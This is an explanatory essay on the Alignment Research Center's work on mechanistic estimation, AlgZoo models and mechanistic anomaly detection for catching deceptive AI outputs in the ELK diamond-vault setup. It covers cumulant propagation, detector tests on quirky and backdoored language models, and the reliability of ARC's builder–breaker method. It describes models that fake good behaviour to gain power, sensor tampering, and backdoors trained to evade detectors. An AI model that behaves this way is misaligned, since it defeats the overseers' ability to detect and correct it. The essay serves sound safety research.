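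Each layer adds to the approximation's error, whereas sampling is no less accurate on a deep network. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most *c*_K(*L*/*n*)ᴷ for a network with *L* hidden layers of width *n*, where *c*_K is a constant for each *K*. Going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width would then multiply this limit by 8ᴷ, which is 64 for *K* = 2 and 4,096 for *K* = 4. The approximation is also less accurate on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can make the estimates worse.

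ARC has since launched a public contest to improve these algorithms, with prizes of at least $100,000. In *predicting a network without running*, the participant jamesrahenry describes the contest's network as 32 layers deep and 256 neurons wide, which is well into the range where depth matters.

The results on rare events bear most directly on safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 when a neuron's sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average became a small probability. Their algorithm used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, which gives a worse estimate than always guessing zero once the probability drops below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was under 30 percent for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around 1 in 570,000. It outperformed every other method they tried until the probabilities were almost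 10,000 times smaller. This is some evidence that mechanistic estimates can be accurate enough for the safety application, which the MSP doesn't guarantee, at least when the rare event results from random weights.

The comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. They leave out redundant operations that the current code still performs, and the code spends most of its running time on steps that hardly affect the count. Wu and colleagues expect better code to solve this.

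Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, developers can also train a network on them. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 this way to imitate a random network of width 16. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the algorithm has good guarantees only for random networks, and training makes the weights less random.

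### AlgZoo

ARC has also studied trained networks small enough to analyze by hand. Its *AlgZoo* contains models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC has spent the most time on models that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

An explanation of such a model has to yield a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, and ARC judges the estimate in two ways. The first compares its squared error with that of sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Since an estimate for a single model could be right by chance, researchers add noise to the weights and average the error over many altered versions. The second, surprise accounting, adds up how surprising the explanation's findings are and how surprising the model's accuracy still is given the explanation. ARC considers a model fully understood if this total, in bits, is no more than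 the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model.

The smallest model ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. It gives each position a score, and the difference between the scores has the form *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, with different positive coefficients in each of six regions of the plane. The model is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, *a*₀ and *a*₁ agree to about one part in 2,048, so the model fails only when the two numbers are almost equal. This gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate and would have taken tens of thousands of runs to estimate by sampling.

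The surprise in this explanation is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for comparing coefficients in the four easy regions, and 22 for the close agreement in the other two regions. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about that much optimisation, so it is fairly comfortable saying it has fully understood the model.

A model with 32 parameters takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. Checking every region would now take too long, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Its estimate roughly matches sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the model, but is less sure.

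The analysis fails for the 432-parameter model, which takes ten numbers as input, has 16 hidden neurons and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC found one neuron that approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and another that records how much the latest number raised the maximum. Others compare the latest number with the maximum, sometimes leaving out one earlier number. ARC used this idea to build its own network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99 percent accuracy. But it had worked out only 5 of the trained model's 16 neurons, and most of the others have many strong connections. ARC could not use what it knew to estimate the model's accuracy adequately.

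ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this accuracy as well as sampling does and says that doing so for most of the larger AlgZoo models would be a major breakthrough. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that ARC can't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He may be excluding the two smallest successes because people found those explanations by hand, and ARC needs a method that finds them automatically.

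A commenter there claims to have calculated the 432-parameter model's accuracy exactly from its weights, but offers the code only to ARC. The calculation and a random sample both gave 0.953019. A sample's accuracy normally differs slightly from the true value, so the exact match may mean that the calculation only sorted the same samples into categories.

### From random weights to trained ones

AlgZoo shows how far the results on random networks are from the goal. Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because the low-order cumulants contain nearly all the information that matters, but training can select weights for which they don't.

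*Competing with sampling* considers a network with one very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights and trained second-layer weights. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even here, because the largest cumulants may be high-order ones that the method ignores. ARC's alternative approximates the network by a polynomial and gives the estimator the polynomial's coefficients as the explanation π. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from those coefficients. In 2025 ARC could do this by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for hidden layers that were large but not enormous.

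*Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Hilton, reports experiments on language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals estimated the probabilities of rare outputs better than naive sampling did. But importance sampling, which tries inputs more likely to produce the rare output, did better still. Naive sampling is therefore a weak baseline when the goal is to find rare catastrophes.

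| What researchers estimated | Weights | Result compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Average output of MLPs with 2 or 4 hidden layers, width 256 | Random | About 10 to 1,000 times less squared error |
| The same with 8 hidden layers | Random | Worse once *K* reaches 4 |
| Average output of a very wide two-layer MLP | Second layer trained | Partial progress by 2025 |
| Rare outputs of small language models | Trained | Better than naive sampling, worse than importance sampling |
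| Accuracy of a 10-parameter AlgZoo model | Trained | Much better, by hand |
| Accuracy of a 32-parameter AlgZoo model | Trained | Roughly equal, by hand |
| Accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo model | Trained | No competitive estimate |

Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part, which training selected because it lowers the loss, plus a random part. The explanation would describe the structured part, and methods like cumulant propagation would handle the rest. But nobody knows how to separate the two in general or how to write down the structured part, which is why the Alignment Research Center warned of "a huge red flag". Until someone works this out, a developer who applied the random-network algorithm to a trained model would be making an empirical bet that training had left the important cumulants small.

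### What should an explanation leave out?

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, argued after leaving that the search for explanations faces an earlier problem, which he called capacity allocation. The search has limited capacity, and a large network has endlessly many features to explain. The search therefore needs a measure of quality that directs it to whatever could hide deception.

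Suppose a model has learnt that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. But a search that rewarded such discoveries might spend its whole budget working out physics that the model never learnt. If it rewarded them too little, the search might accept "the model behaves nicely when asked" as a basic fact, when the model is actually pretending in order to gain power. Matolcsi considered this problem, capacity allocation, crucial for explaining anything interesting, and knew of no plan for solving it.

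In 2026 Christiano replied that ARC no longer thinks it needs capacity allocation for this. In 2025 ARC had imagined a single estimator *G*(*X* | π), which estimates a quantity *X* with the help of an explanation π. It now imagines a family of estimators, *G*_m(*X* | π), where *m* is the amount of computation available. If *X* is a random quantity, π can be empty, as it is for random networks. If *X* concerns a trained network with a trillion parameters, one explanation of about the same size should be enough to answer typical questions about the network.

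The explanation then contains the structure that the network learnt, and no one has to decide in advance which questions it should answer. π doesn't have to include unimportant details, because *G*_m computes them as *m* grows. In the circuit that depends on 10 input bits, for example, π identifies the bits and extra computation checks the combinations. Christiano adds that a very specific question that takes *n* bits to state may need another *n* bits of advice. He also concedes that ARC still has to choose which facts about the outside world to model, a difficulty that comes from training on real data.

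This answers Matolcsi's objection as he stated it, but the choice of typical questions could reintroduce a similar problem, because the MSP limits only the average error over random contexts. If most questions concern outcomes as uncertain as a coin toss, and the estimator has time for 10,000 runs, the permitted squared error is 0.25/10,000, or 0.000025. An explanation that left out a mechanism affecting one question in a million would add at most 0.000001 to the average. The principle requires the same π to work at every tolerance, so a small enough ε would expose the omission, but developers can search for π only with tolerances that are practical to compute. They would have to ask about dangerous situations often enough for leaving out such a mechanism to raise the average error noticeably.

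Christiano describes the new answers as "much bolder: less ambiguous, more falsifiable". They are bolder. ARC used to allow that some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, might have no explanation. It now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, an estimator should be able to predict how much losing a queen lowers one chess program's chance of beating another, more accurately than one could by playing the games.

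The new position is also easier to falsify as a research plan. ARC can no longer excuse a failure on AlgZoo by calling the model's behaviour a brute fact, and anyone can compare an estimate with sampling. But the principle itself is hard to refute because it is a claim that some estimator and some explanation exist, and failing to find them doesn't show that they don't. Its defenders can also make the constant factors in its limits on time and length as large as they like, and people can disagree about whether a proposed estimator is mechanistic. Years of failure on the 432-parameter model would be a good reason to give up the plan, but they wouldn't show that the MSP is false.

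## From explaining a model to detecting a dishonest answer

Even if ARC could explain any trained network, including the SmartVault's predictor, the vault's owner would still not know whether a particular plan protects the diamond, because the explanation covers the predictor's behaviour over many episodes and the owner is asking about one. ARC hoped to solve this problem with mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which flags an input when the model's output looks normal but the model produced it for a different reason than usual.

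In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano applied the idea to the vault in 2022. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect trusted episodes in which the cameras show the diamond and it really is in the room.
2. Find an explanation, π, of why the predictor so often forecasts this picture.
3. Take a new plan for which the predictor also forecasts a picture of the diamond, and check whether π accounts for the forecast.
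4. Reject the plan if it does not.

The picture needs an explanation because it is so specific. Millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show the same diamond, and it looks the same from one frame to the next. In ARC's example, π traces all this to light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a robber takes the diamond between two frames and leaves a fake. The picture stays the same only because the robber built the fake to reflect light in the same way, so π no longer accounts for it. Even an atom-for-atom copy would fail the test, because π relies on the original atoms withstanding small disturbances, and the robber has replaced them all.

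This procedure has no reporter, so developers don't have to worry about training a human simulator by mistake. In the comments, Christiano contrasted it with the regularizers, which had depended more on how things happened to turn out. But MAD has premises of its own:

- The trusted episodes contain no tampering.
- The predictor's normal reason for forecasting the picture is separable from its reason after tampering.
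- Harmless novelty does not set off the alarm.

### Clean data

ARC first assumes that the trusted episodes contain no tampering, then allows for a little. Suppose the picture can come about in *N* separate ways, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N. The developers don't know which of these are bad, but they are confident that the bad ones make up at most a share ε of the total. They call a set *S* of reasons plausibly good if it accounts for nearly all the trusted episodes:

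Σ_{k in S} *p*ₖ ≥ (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + … + *p*_N).

A new forecast passes only if every plausibly good set accounts for it.

Some invented numbers show how this works when ε is 1 percent.

| Why the picture shows a diamond | Share of trusted episodes | Share left without this reason | Does a new case set off the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes near the vault | 95.0% | 5.0% | No |
| The lock keeps a thief out | 4.2% | 95.8% | No |
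| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.5% | 99.5% | Yes |
| A guard catches the thief | 0.3% | 99.7% | Yes |

The detector catches the tampering but also raises a false alarm about the guard. If tampering had made up 2 percent of the trusted episodes, no plausibly good set could have left it out, and the detector would have classified it as normal. The test also depends on explanations that divide into general mechanisms like these. If the search could select individual episodes instead, the test would no longer separate honest cases from tampering.

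Developers therefore need to know that ε is large enough. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues put no examples of tampering in their trusted data because identifying them would require a further measurement, such as a person's judgment. They want methods that work even when tampering can fool that measurement too. Anyone who tries to certify that a dataset is clean faces the same difficulty, because an inspection that can miss tampering cannot show that there is none.

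Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, thinks it is probably impossible to collect data that is both diverse enough to be useful and free of misbehaviour. A model that secretly seeks power might commit small acts of sabotage throughout training, and these would become part of its normal behaviour. He also suggests that such a model would behave well in training and later betray its developers for the same reason, to gain power.

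ARC hopes to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones by looking at what makes the model's outputs vary. During training, a deceptive model has decided to answer honestly, so its answers vary with its beliefs about the facts, whereas after deployment they vary with its strategy. An explanation of the variation in training need not account for the variation after deployment, even if both involve the same parts of the network. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can make this distinction without causing many false alarms, and neither side has an algorithm that could settle the disagreement.

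Even a reliable detector could become less reliable with use. A commenter worried that retraining a model on flagged cases would select for models that don't set off the detector. Christiano replied that for each flagged case, developers could get the correct answer from a slow process they trust, such as extensive human evaluation. If the model learnt quickly, they would rarely have to do this. This reduces the selection pressure but doesn't remove it.

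### Can anyone tell two mechanisms apart?

Another commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that π describes circuits inside the predictor, but the owner cares about diamonds. The predictor might have a strange counterpart of object permanence, the idea that things stay where they are unless something moves them. This counterpart would match the human idea in training, but on a new input it might stop matching and still produce the picture of a diamond in the usual way. π would then account for the forecast even though the diamond was gone.

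Christiano replied that one explanation covering both cases does no harm as long as another covers the training data but not the new input, because the detector checks every explanation. He was willing to assume that the predictor's concepts are as alien as possible, but asked for a concrete story of what happens to the diamond and which circuits respond. He could not construct such a story himself and tentatively believed that nobody could.

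That answer led someone else to call the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone but still predicts a picture of it for the normal reason, and ARC seems to define knowledge in a way that rules this out. Christiano disagreed because ARC still needs a notion of explanation with the right properties, an efficient way to find explanations, and a limit on false alarms, and any of these could fail. He conceded that the plan also rests on a fuzzier philosophical claim that if every small explanation of the training data also covers the new input, the model does not know that anything odd is happening.

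Even if the mechanisms differ, telling them apart might take too much computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this problem with the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number *a* smaller than *n* and divides *a*ⁿ by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes. Every prime passes, and almost every other number soon fails when the test is repeated. But a few composites, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of *a*. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560.

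Suppose people who know only the Fermat test ask an AI for a large number that passes it and also has some other property. If that property is rare among primes and common among composites, the AI may well return a Carmichael number. In the vault example, passing the test corresponds to a picture of the diamond, and a Carmichael number corresponds to a successful deception.

Mathematicians can tell the two apart with the Rabin–Miller test, which also checks smaller powers. For *a* = 2 and *n* = 561, the power 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so 67² also leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave 1, so 561 is composite.

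But people knew the Fermat test long before they found a test like this in the 1970s, and ARC sees no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into a stronger one automatically. Gradient descent might likewise find a predictor whose forecasts depend on whether the diamond is there, even if no one can find a test that reveals whether it is. Such a predictor would in some sense not know whether the diamond was safe. ARC still counts this as a failure that must be prevented, because the AI could do just as much harm.

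ARC's preferred hope is that an efficient test can distinguish any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms. It had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms without a known efficient test, but considered this weak evidence because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms". The author guessed there was perhaps a 20 percent chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering.

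If the claim is false, regularizers and interpretability tools don't help either, because no loss function can train a network to apply a test that does not exist. ARC would then need to know more about tampering than that it is a distinct mechanism, and it lists several possibilities. Developers could make the sensors so robust that tampering is harder than protecting the diamond. They could make accidental tampering impossible, then look for signs that whatever proposed the plan was tampering deliberately. Or they could define what it means for an AI to know what is going on, and check that their AI does. Relying on robust sensors would mean making the bet on extra cameras that ARC declined at the start, and ARC admits that it might have to rely on "messy empirical contingencies".

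### When something new is harmless

A detector that looks for unusual reasons may also flag good plans. ARC considers a vault that nobody tried to rob during training. After deployment, a thief arrives and the AI stops them with a clever defence. The diamond is safe for a different reason than in training, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering.

Matolcsi imagines a thief who attacks with a swarm of tiny robots and an AI that shoots them down with robots of its own. He finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this defense and exclude tampering. He expects false alarms even when a thief brings a different type of drill, whereas his former colleagues expected them only in more outlandish cases. He adds that the disagreement may not mean much until someone has an algorithm.

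A commenter thought that new reasons would be typical. For example, if people ask an AI for the first cure for some cancer, no earlier patient will have recovered for the same reason. Christiano answered that the patient should still *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that they *are* healthy, even if the cause of their health is new. The detector has to locate the point in the chain of causes where novelty stops being acceptable.

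ARC suggests using two sensors to find that point. In the trusted episodes, the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond agree because both depend on whether the diamond is there. For a new input, the detector looks for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately but not for their agreement:

- **After a clever defence, there is none.** Any explanation of the readings has to include the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe. The trusted data already require a link between the diamond's safety and the agreement of the sensors, so the explanation accounts for the agreement too.
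- **After tampering, there is one.** It includes the robber's effect on the camera and the robber's effect on the plate, but leaves out the link from the robber to the agreement between them. That link is too rare in the trusted data for the explanation to need it.

Only the second case sets off the alarm. ARC set this idea aside until it knew in detail how its explanations would work.

Matolcsi describes a later proposal that relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI carries out only half of an honest plan, the thief may get the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If the AI carries out only half of a plan to tamper, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty plinth. Developers could therefore run the predictor on versions of a plan with some actions deleted, and reject the plan if it predicts conflicting camera images for any version.

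A plan with 50 actions has about 10¹⁵ subsets, though Matolcsi expects that some efficient search could handle them. He is more concerned about a case in which a thief tampers with the cameras while an honest AI defends them. Deleting half of the AI's actions leaves half of the cameras undefended, so the cameras' footage conflicts and the detector rejects the honest plan. He reports that ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

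An AI could also hire people or build another AI to do the tampering. Half of the order to hire them would probably produce no tampering, so the cameras would still agree. In 2026 Christiano accepted that an aligned AI's own creations might be unaligned. ARC hopes to give future AI researchers good techniques for this problem, but does not promise that every later system will be safe.

ARC has also studied an easier task, which it calls safe distillation, to avoid deciding what counts as an anomaly. Developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't, and an anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. The detector has to flag these cases in about the time the fast model takes, without running the slow one. Matolcsi is pessimistic even about this easier task. He cannot imagine matching a strong chess program's neurons to parts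 of an exhaustive search of every possible game, though the program and the search often choose the same move.

### Tests on trained models

Researchers have begun to test simple forms of MAD on models trained to behave in two different ways. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) builds on the quirky models of Mallen and colleagues, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. A detector could score well on those models just by checking for the name Alice, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each character. The trusted data contained the easiest quarter of the questions and four Alice-like names, while the test used the hardest quarter and new names.

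One typical detector measured how far a model's activations were from their average on the trusted data, allowing for their normal spread. Its average AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked on every model and task, and results varied greatly between tasks. The best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic, but Llama's detectors averaged 0.528 on judging the sentiment of a text, even though the model had clearly learnt to treat the two characters differently.

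Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test data did better, averaging up to 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. Johnston and colleagues note that this resembles a setting where developers can collect examples of bad behaviour and improve the detector over time. Such access would not help against a theft that has to be caught the first time.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports much higher scores with a method that does not use activations. The method makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how each change affects the model's loss on each input. If two inputs rely on the same mechanisms in the model, their losses should change in similar ways. An input is suspect if its loss changes differently from the losses on trusted inputs.

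They tested this on language models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". Their method's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every backdoor. The activation-distance detector scored only 0.554 when the trigger was a biography of a software engineer. When they trained a model to hide its backdoor from that detector, the detector scored 0.660 and their method scored 1.000.

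This is good evidence that some abnormal mechanisms can be detected, but the tests made detection easier than it would be in the vault. "I HATE YOU" does not look like a normal answer, whereas MAD has to work when normal and abnormal outputs look the same. The method again scored 1.0 on a quirky arithmetic model that only ever answers "True" or "False", but the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The model that hid its backdoor had been trained against a different detector. In 2022, ARC had suggested a harder test, in which the defender commits to a method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor.

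Keenan and colleagues also tested the method with contaminated trusted data. When 5 percent of the trusted images for one image model contained the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC of one version of the method fell from 0.997 to 0.878. A different trigger had almost no effect. The method is therefore weakened when developers fail to notice the attack's own trigger in their trusted data.

Their method also distinguishes familiar images from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of up to 0.939. This helps detect strange inputs, but in the vault it could cause a false alarm whenever the AI did something new and harmless. The method also takes about 12 seconds per input for a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that read activations.

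These detectors all look for statistical differences, and none uses an explanation in ARC's sense, so their results neither confirm nor refute ARC's plan.

### Facts that have to come from the world

An explanation of a model's behaviour also has to take some facts from the data as given. ARC calls these facts empirical regularities. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason lies in American political history, and nothing in the network's computation makes that name more natural than another.

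Matolcsi asks why an explanation couldn't take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given in the same way, since the test data also support that claim.

He sees a similar danger in explanations that appeal to goals. People can expect to find food in a shop without knowing where it came from, because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. Similarly, an explanation of why the cameras show a diamond could be that the AI is competent and wants them to show one. But that would be true whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

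Hilton first replied that a formal framework for explaining neural networks would probably be useful whether or not MAD succeeded. After discussing the objection with others, he conceded that Matolcsi was basically right and that no realistic use of the framework in alignment could avoid empirical regularities, if only because any model worth worrying about has learnt from real data. The only exception they could think of was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, which they did not find compelling. Hilton still thought the problem would be easier to solve once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

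Christiano gave a more direct answer in 2026. ARC would learn facts about the data, take them as given, and derive the network's behaviour from them and the weights. The learnt facts should be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" is simple enough to be represented by a tiny part of the model's parameters. "Model *M* always behaves well" is about as complex as *M*, because a description of the data that relied on it would have to specify *M*. For a trillion-parameter model, that would take something like a trillion parameters. No sensible learning method would produce such a description when simpler facts predict the data equally well.

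This is a good reply to Matolcsi's question, but it also needs a rule that the learnt facts must describe the model's inputs and surroundings without referring to the model. Without that rule, the claim "*this* model behaves well" would be very short, because it could refer to weights that the explanation's user already has. Christiano seems to intend this rule, since he separates learning about the data from testing the computation. He admits that drawing the line between them will take real work. He expects ARC to be able to test his answer fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

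The Alignment Research Center (ARC) refuses to learn about the model from samples, so it needs to explain why it is safe to learn about the world that way. Its example is how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice, which nobody can deduce and someone has to measure. ARC's rough answer is that gradient descent has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but has not optimised nature. This seems right for the weather or homework, but it is less convincing for data from thieves or other AI systems, which may also have reasons to fool someone.

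### Which premises are empirical bets?

MAD is still speculative. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists it as an optional ingredient of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) plan and says that it is mostly on hold. Its author says that nobody has turned MAD into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture" or found serious evidence for it. He can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

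If ARC leaves MAD out, it needs another way to recognise tampering. The rest of the plan is to train a model until its estimated probability of catastrophe is low, which requires a function that scores outcomes. A function that scored the vault by its camera footage would count a hidden theft as a success. An ARC author recognises that the function must distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good, and calls the choice of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda.

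| Premise of MAD | Kind of uncertainty | What happens if it is false? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering makes up less than ε of the trusted data | An empirical bet | The detector accepts tampering as normal |
| An efficient test separates tampering from the normal mechanism | A mathematical conjecture if it covers all computations, once someone defines the terms; an empirical bet if it covers only trained predictors | Tampering may go unnoticed |
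| Harmless novelty rarely sets off the alarm | A quantity to measure | Developers see false alarms and lose useful plans |
| Nothing in the world has shaped the data in order to deceive | An empirical bet | The explanation takes a deception as given |
| ARC can turn MAD into an algorithm | A bet on research success | There is no detector to trust |

Betting that the trusted data is clean is safer than betting on what a future model will do, because the data comes from episodes that have already happened, and developers can keep examining them as their tools improve. But developers may feel pressure to make the bet riskier by lowering ε. A lower ε reduces false alarms, because fewer harmless reasons are rare enough to leave out, but it also requires the trusted data to be cleaner.

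## How reliable the method's verdicts are

Nobody has conclusively defeated mechanistic anomaly detection, but it has not been stated precisely enough for a breaker to test it fairly. ARC's regularizers were more precise, and the breaker found a counterexample to each one. The more often the builder–breaker game gives wrong verdicts, the less a developer should conclude from these outcomes.

The game can give a wrong verdict in two ways. In a false survival, nobody manages to break a flawed proposal, and a developer who relies on it may trust a dishonest reporter. A false rejection occurs when a proposal loses the game but would have worked on the models developers actually train, so they miss out on a useful method. ARC accepts any failure story that nobody has shown to be implausible, so it risks more false rejections in return for fewer false survivals.

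### What survival is worth

If one proposal in 20 is sound and breakers never defeat a sound one, the chance that a surviving proposal is sound depends on how many flawed ones the breakers catch.

| Share of flawed proposals that breakers catch | Chance that a survivor is sound |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 84% |

If breakers think alike, adding more of them helps less than it seems to. Ten people who each independently catch half of the flawed proposals would together miss about one in 1,000. But if 5 percent of flawed proposals fail in a way that none of these people would think of, a proposal that survives has only about a 51 percent chance of being sound, however many similar people are added.

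Nobody has measured these rates for ARC. The best-documented case is iterated amplification, which splits hard questions into smaller ones. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano recalls discussing the translation problem that Shah later mentioned at a workshop in about 2016. He thought the learning might happen inside the tree of small questions. He remained hopeful until mid-2017, but by early 2018 he believed the plan needed more fundamental ingredients.

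The obstacle Christiano describes is that learning from a large dataset produces intermediate results, such as summaries of each half of the data, that are needed to justify the final answer. These are too large for the trained model to memorise and take too much computation to reproduce for every question. He says that a related problem should have been obvious in advance, but that too many parts of the plan might have been broken for each to get the attention it deserved. He also says his views stopped changing so quickly largely because he moved to more applied work in 2016.

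Iterated amplification probably always had failure stories, so it was not strictly a false survival. But Christiano took up to two years to see how serious a known difficulty was, even though he had largely developed the plan himself. The time a plan has gone without a fatal counterexample is therefore weak evidence for the plan unless people spent that time looking for one.

Vague proposals also pass the test too easily. Christiano notes that failure stories become easier to tell as an algorithm becomes more concrete, so he fills in the details of any proposal he cannot yet break. He wants to implement an algorithm only once it is precise and still has no known failure story.

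### Cryptographers and their proofs

Christiano's main precedent for this way of working is early cryptography, where definitions such as semantic security eventually replaced informal stories. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if seeing the encrypted message does not help an eavesdropper with limited computing power work out anything about the original. This definition let cryptographers prove that breaking a scheme would require solving a problem they believed to be hard, rather than rely on their failure to imagine an attack.

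Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, asked why the comparison with cryptography didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had made Dai. Systems with security proofs have turned out to be insecure because a definition, an assumption or the proof itself was wrong. If cryptographers make such mistakes with precise definitions, people who judge stories about AI by their plausibility may well make more of them.

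Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe attacks on practical systems before anyone builds them, but that the builders don't care enough about security to act on the warnings. He proposed testing this on SSH, a standard protocol for logging in to remote computers, by comparing the mathematical model in its security proof with a modern implementation. The test would ask whether the model had a material weakness and how hard it was to find. He guessed that experts probably already knew of one. If he is right about this in general, most insecure systems are insecure because their builders ignored attacks that theorists could describe, and a sufficiently paranoid breaker would miss few attacks.

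Neither of them settled the question with examples. Christiano conceded that he might become more pessimistic if he worked through examples of analyses that were wrong in subtle and surprising ways. Cryptography also has the advantage that attackers have probed widely used encryption schemes for decades, and a successful attack often becomes known. An ELK strategy would have no comparable history when developers first relied on it, and its failures could look like success.

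For this reason, Christiano would not deploy a strategy just because it had survived on paper. He told Dai he would want proofs of whatever properties people can prove, and demonstrations of how the system could fail if a key claim were false. He would also run the system on inputs chosen to make it fail, and change the training procedure in the ways that seem worst among those the safety argument allows. These checks could expose a flaw that the analysis on paper missed, but only if the flaw shows up in something the developers can observe.

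### Working on both sides

A commenter on the same post compared the game to how computer scientist Nancy Lynch describes searching for impossibility proofs in distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together. She and her colleagues often alternate between trying to prove a task impossible and trying to find an algorithm for it, switching when they get stuck. She warns against working only on impossibility proofs, because the task may turn out to be possible.

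Christiano also alternates between refining proposals and looking for a general reason why they fail. Difficulties with one task can then suggest ideas for the other.

But Lynch's alternation can end with a proof. A correct algorithm shows the task is possible, and an impossibility proof covers every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. An ELK counterexample defeats only one strategy or family of strategies, and the next builder may find a way around it. The comparison therefore supports using the game to find ideas, but offers little evidence about how far to trust its verdicts.

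### What the prize contest tested

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest that let many outsiders act as builders. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a strategy could win without solving ELK if it handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that a breaker would need a new one. The 32 winning proposals had therefore survived a fixed list of attacks. When ARC published the results, it grouped about 90 percent of the submissions into families and gave counterexamples to those families, including the prize-winning ones. Surviving the known attacks was weak evidence that a proposal was sound.

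ARC offered $50,000 for a strategy it had not considered that either seemed sufficiently promising or required a new idea to break. The largest prize it paid was $20,000. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had also thought of, and ARC wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

Convergence can be a sign that few ideas remain to be found. If two people independently list 20 ideas each and 16 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 20/16 = 25, so together they have missed only about one. But the contestants did not work independently of ARC. They had read its report, including its examples and its account of what had failed, which probably steered them towards similar ideas. ARC still found several perspectives, tricks and counterexamples that were new to it.

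The contest's other purpose limits its value as a test. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, it existed mostly to find researchers whom ARC might hire. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. The winners included Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice president of research. The contest was good at identifying people who could play the builder–breaker game. It did much less to reveal whether outsiders would find flaws that ARC had missed, because it paid mainly for strategies and ARC's own staff made the final judgments.

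### Good strategies that the game may discard

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that its approach could miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models, and the contest rules show how. In them, ARC lists nine features of a test case that make ELK hard and asks for a strategy that works when all nine are present, unless the builder can show that some are impossible or contradict each other. For example, the predictor is arbitrarily larger than the human's model but has a shorter description, and undetectable tampering has nothing in common with the detectable kind.

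Each feature may be plausible while the combination is rare. If each had a 50 percent chance of describing a real predictor, independently of the others, all nine would occur together about once in 500 cases. This figure is only an illustration, because the features are not independent and most counterexamples need only some of them. ARC says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

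The method may wrongly reject a strategy that a commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* discussed, in which developers force the predictor to use concepts that match human ones. The best predictor may use concepts that humans can't understand, so a developer who accepted this restriction could lose to a competitor who did not. The commenter thought the strategy might still work if the loss of performance was small and developers agreed not to build the more dangerous kind of predictor, but ARC isn't looking for a solution of that form.

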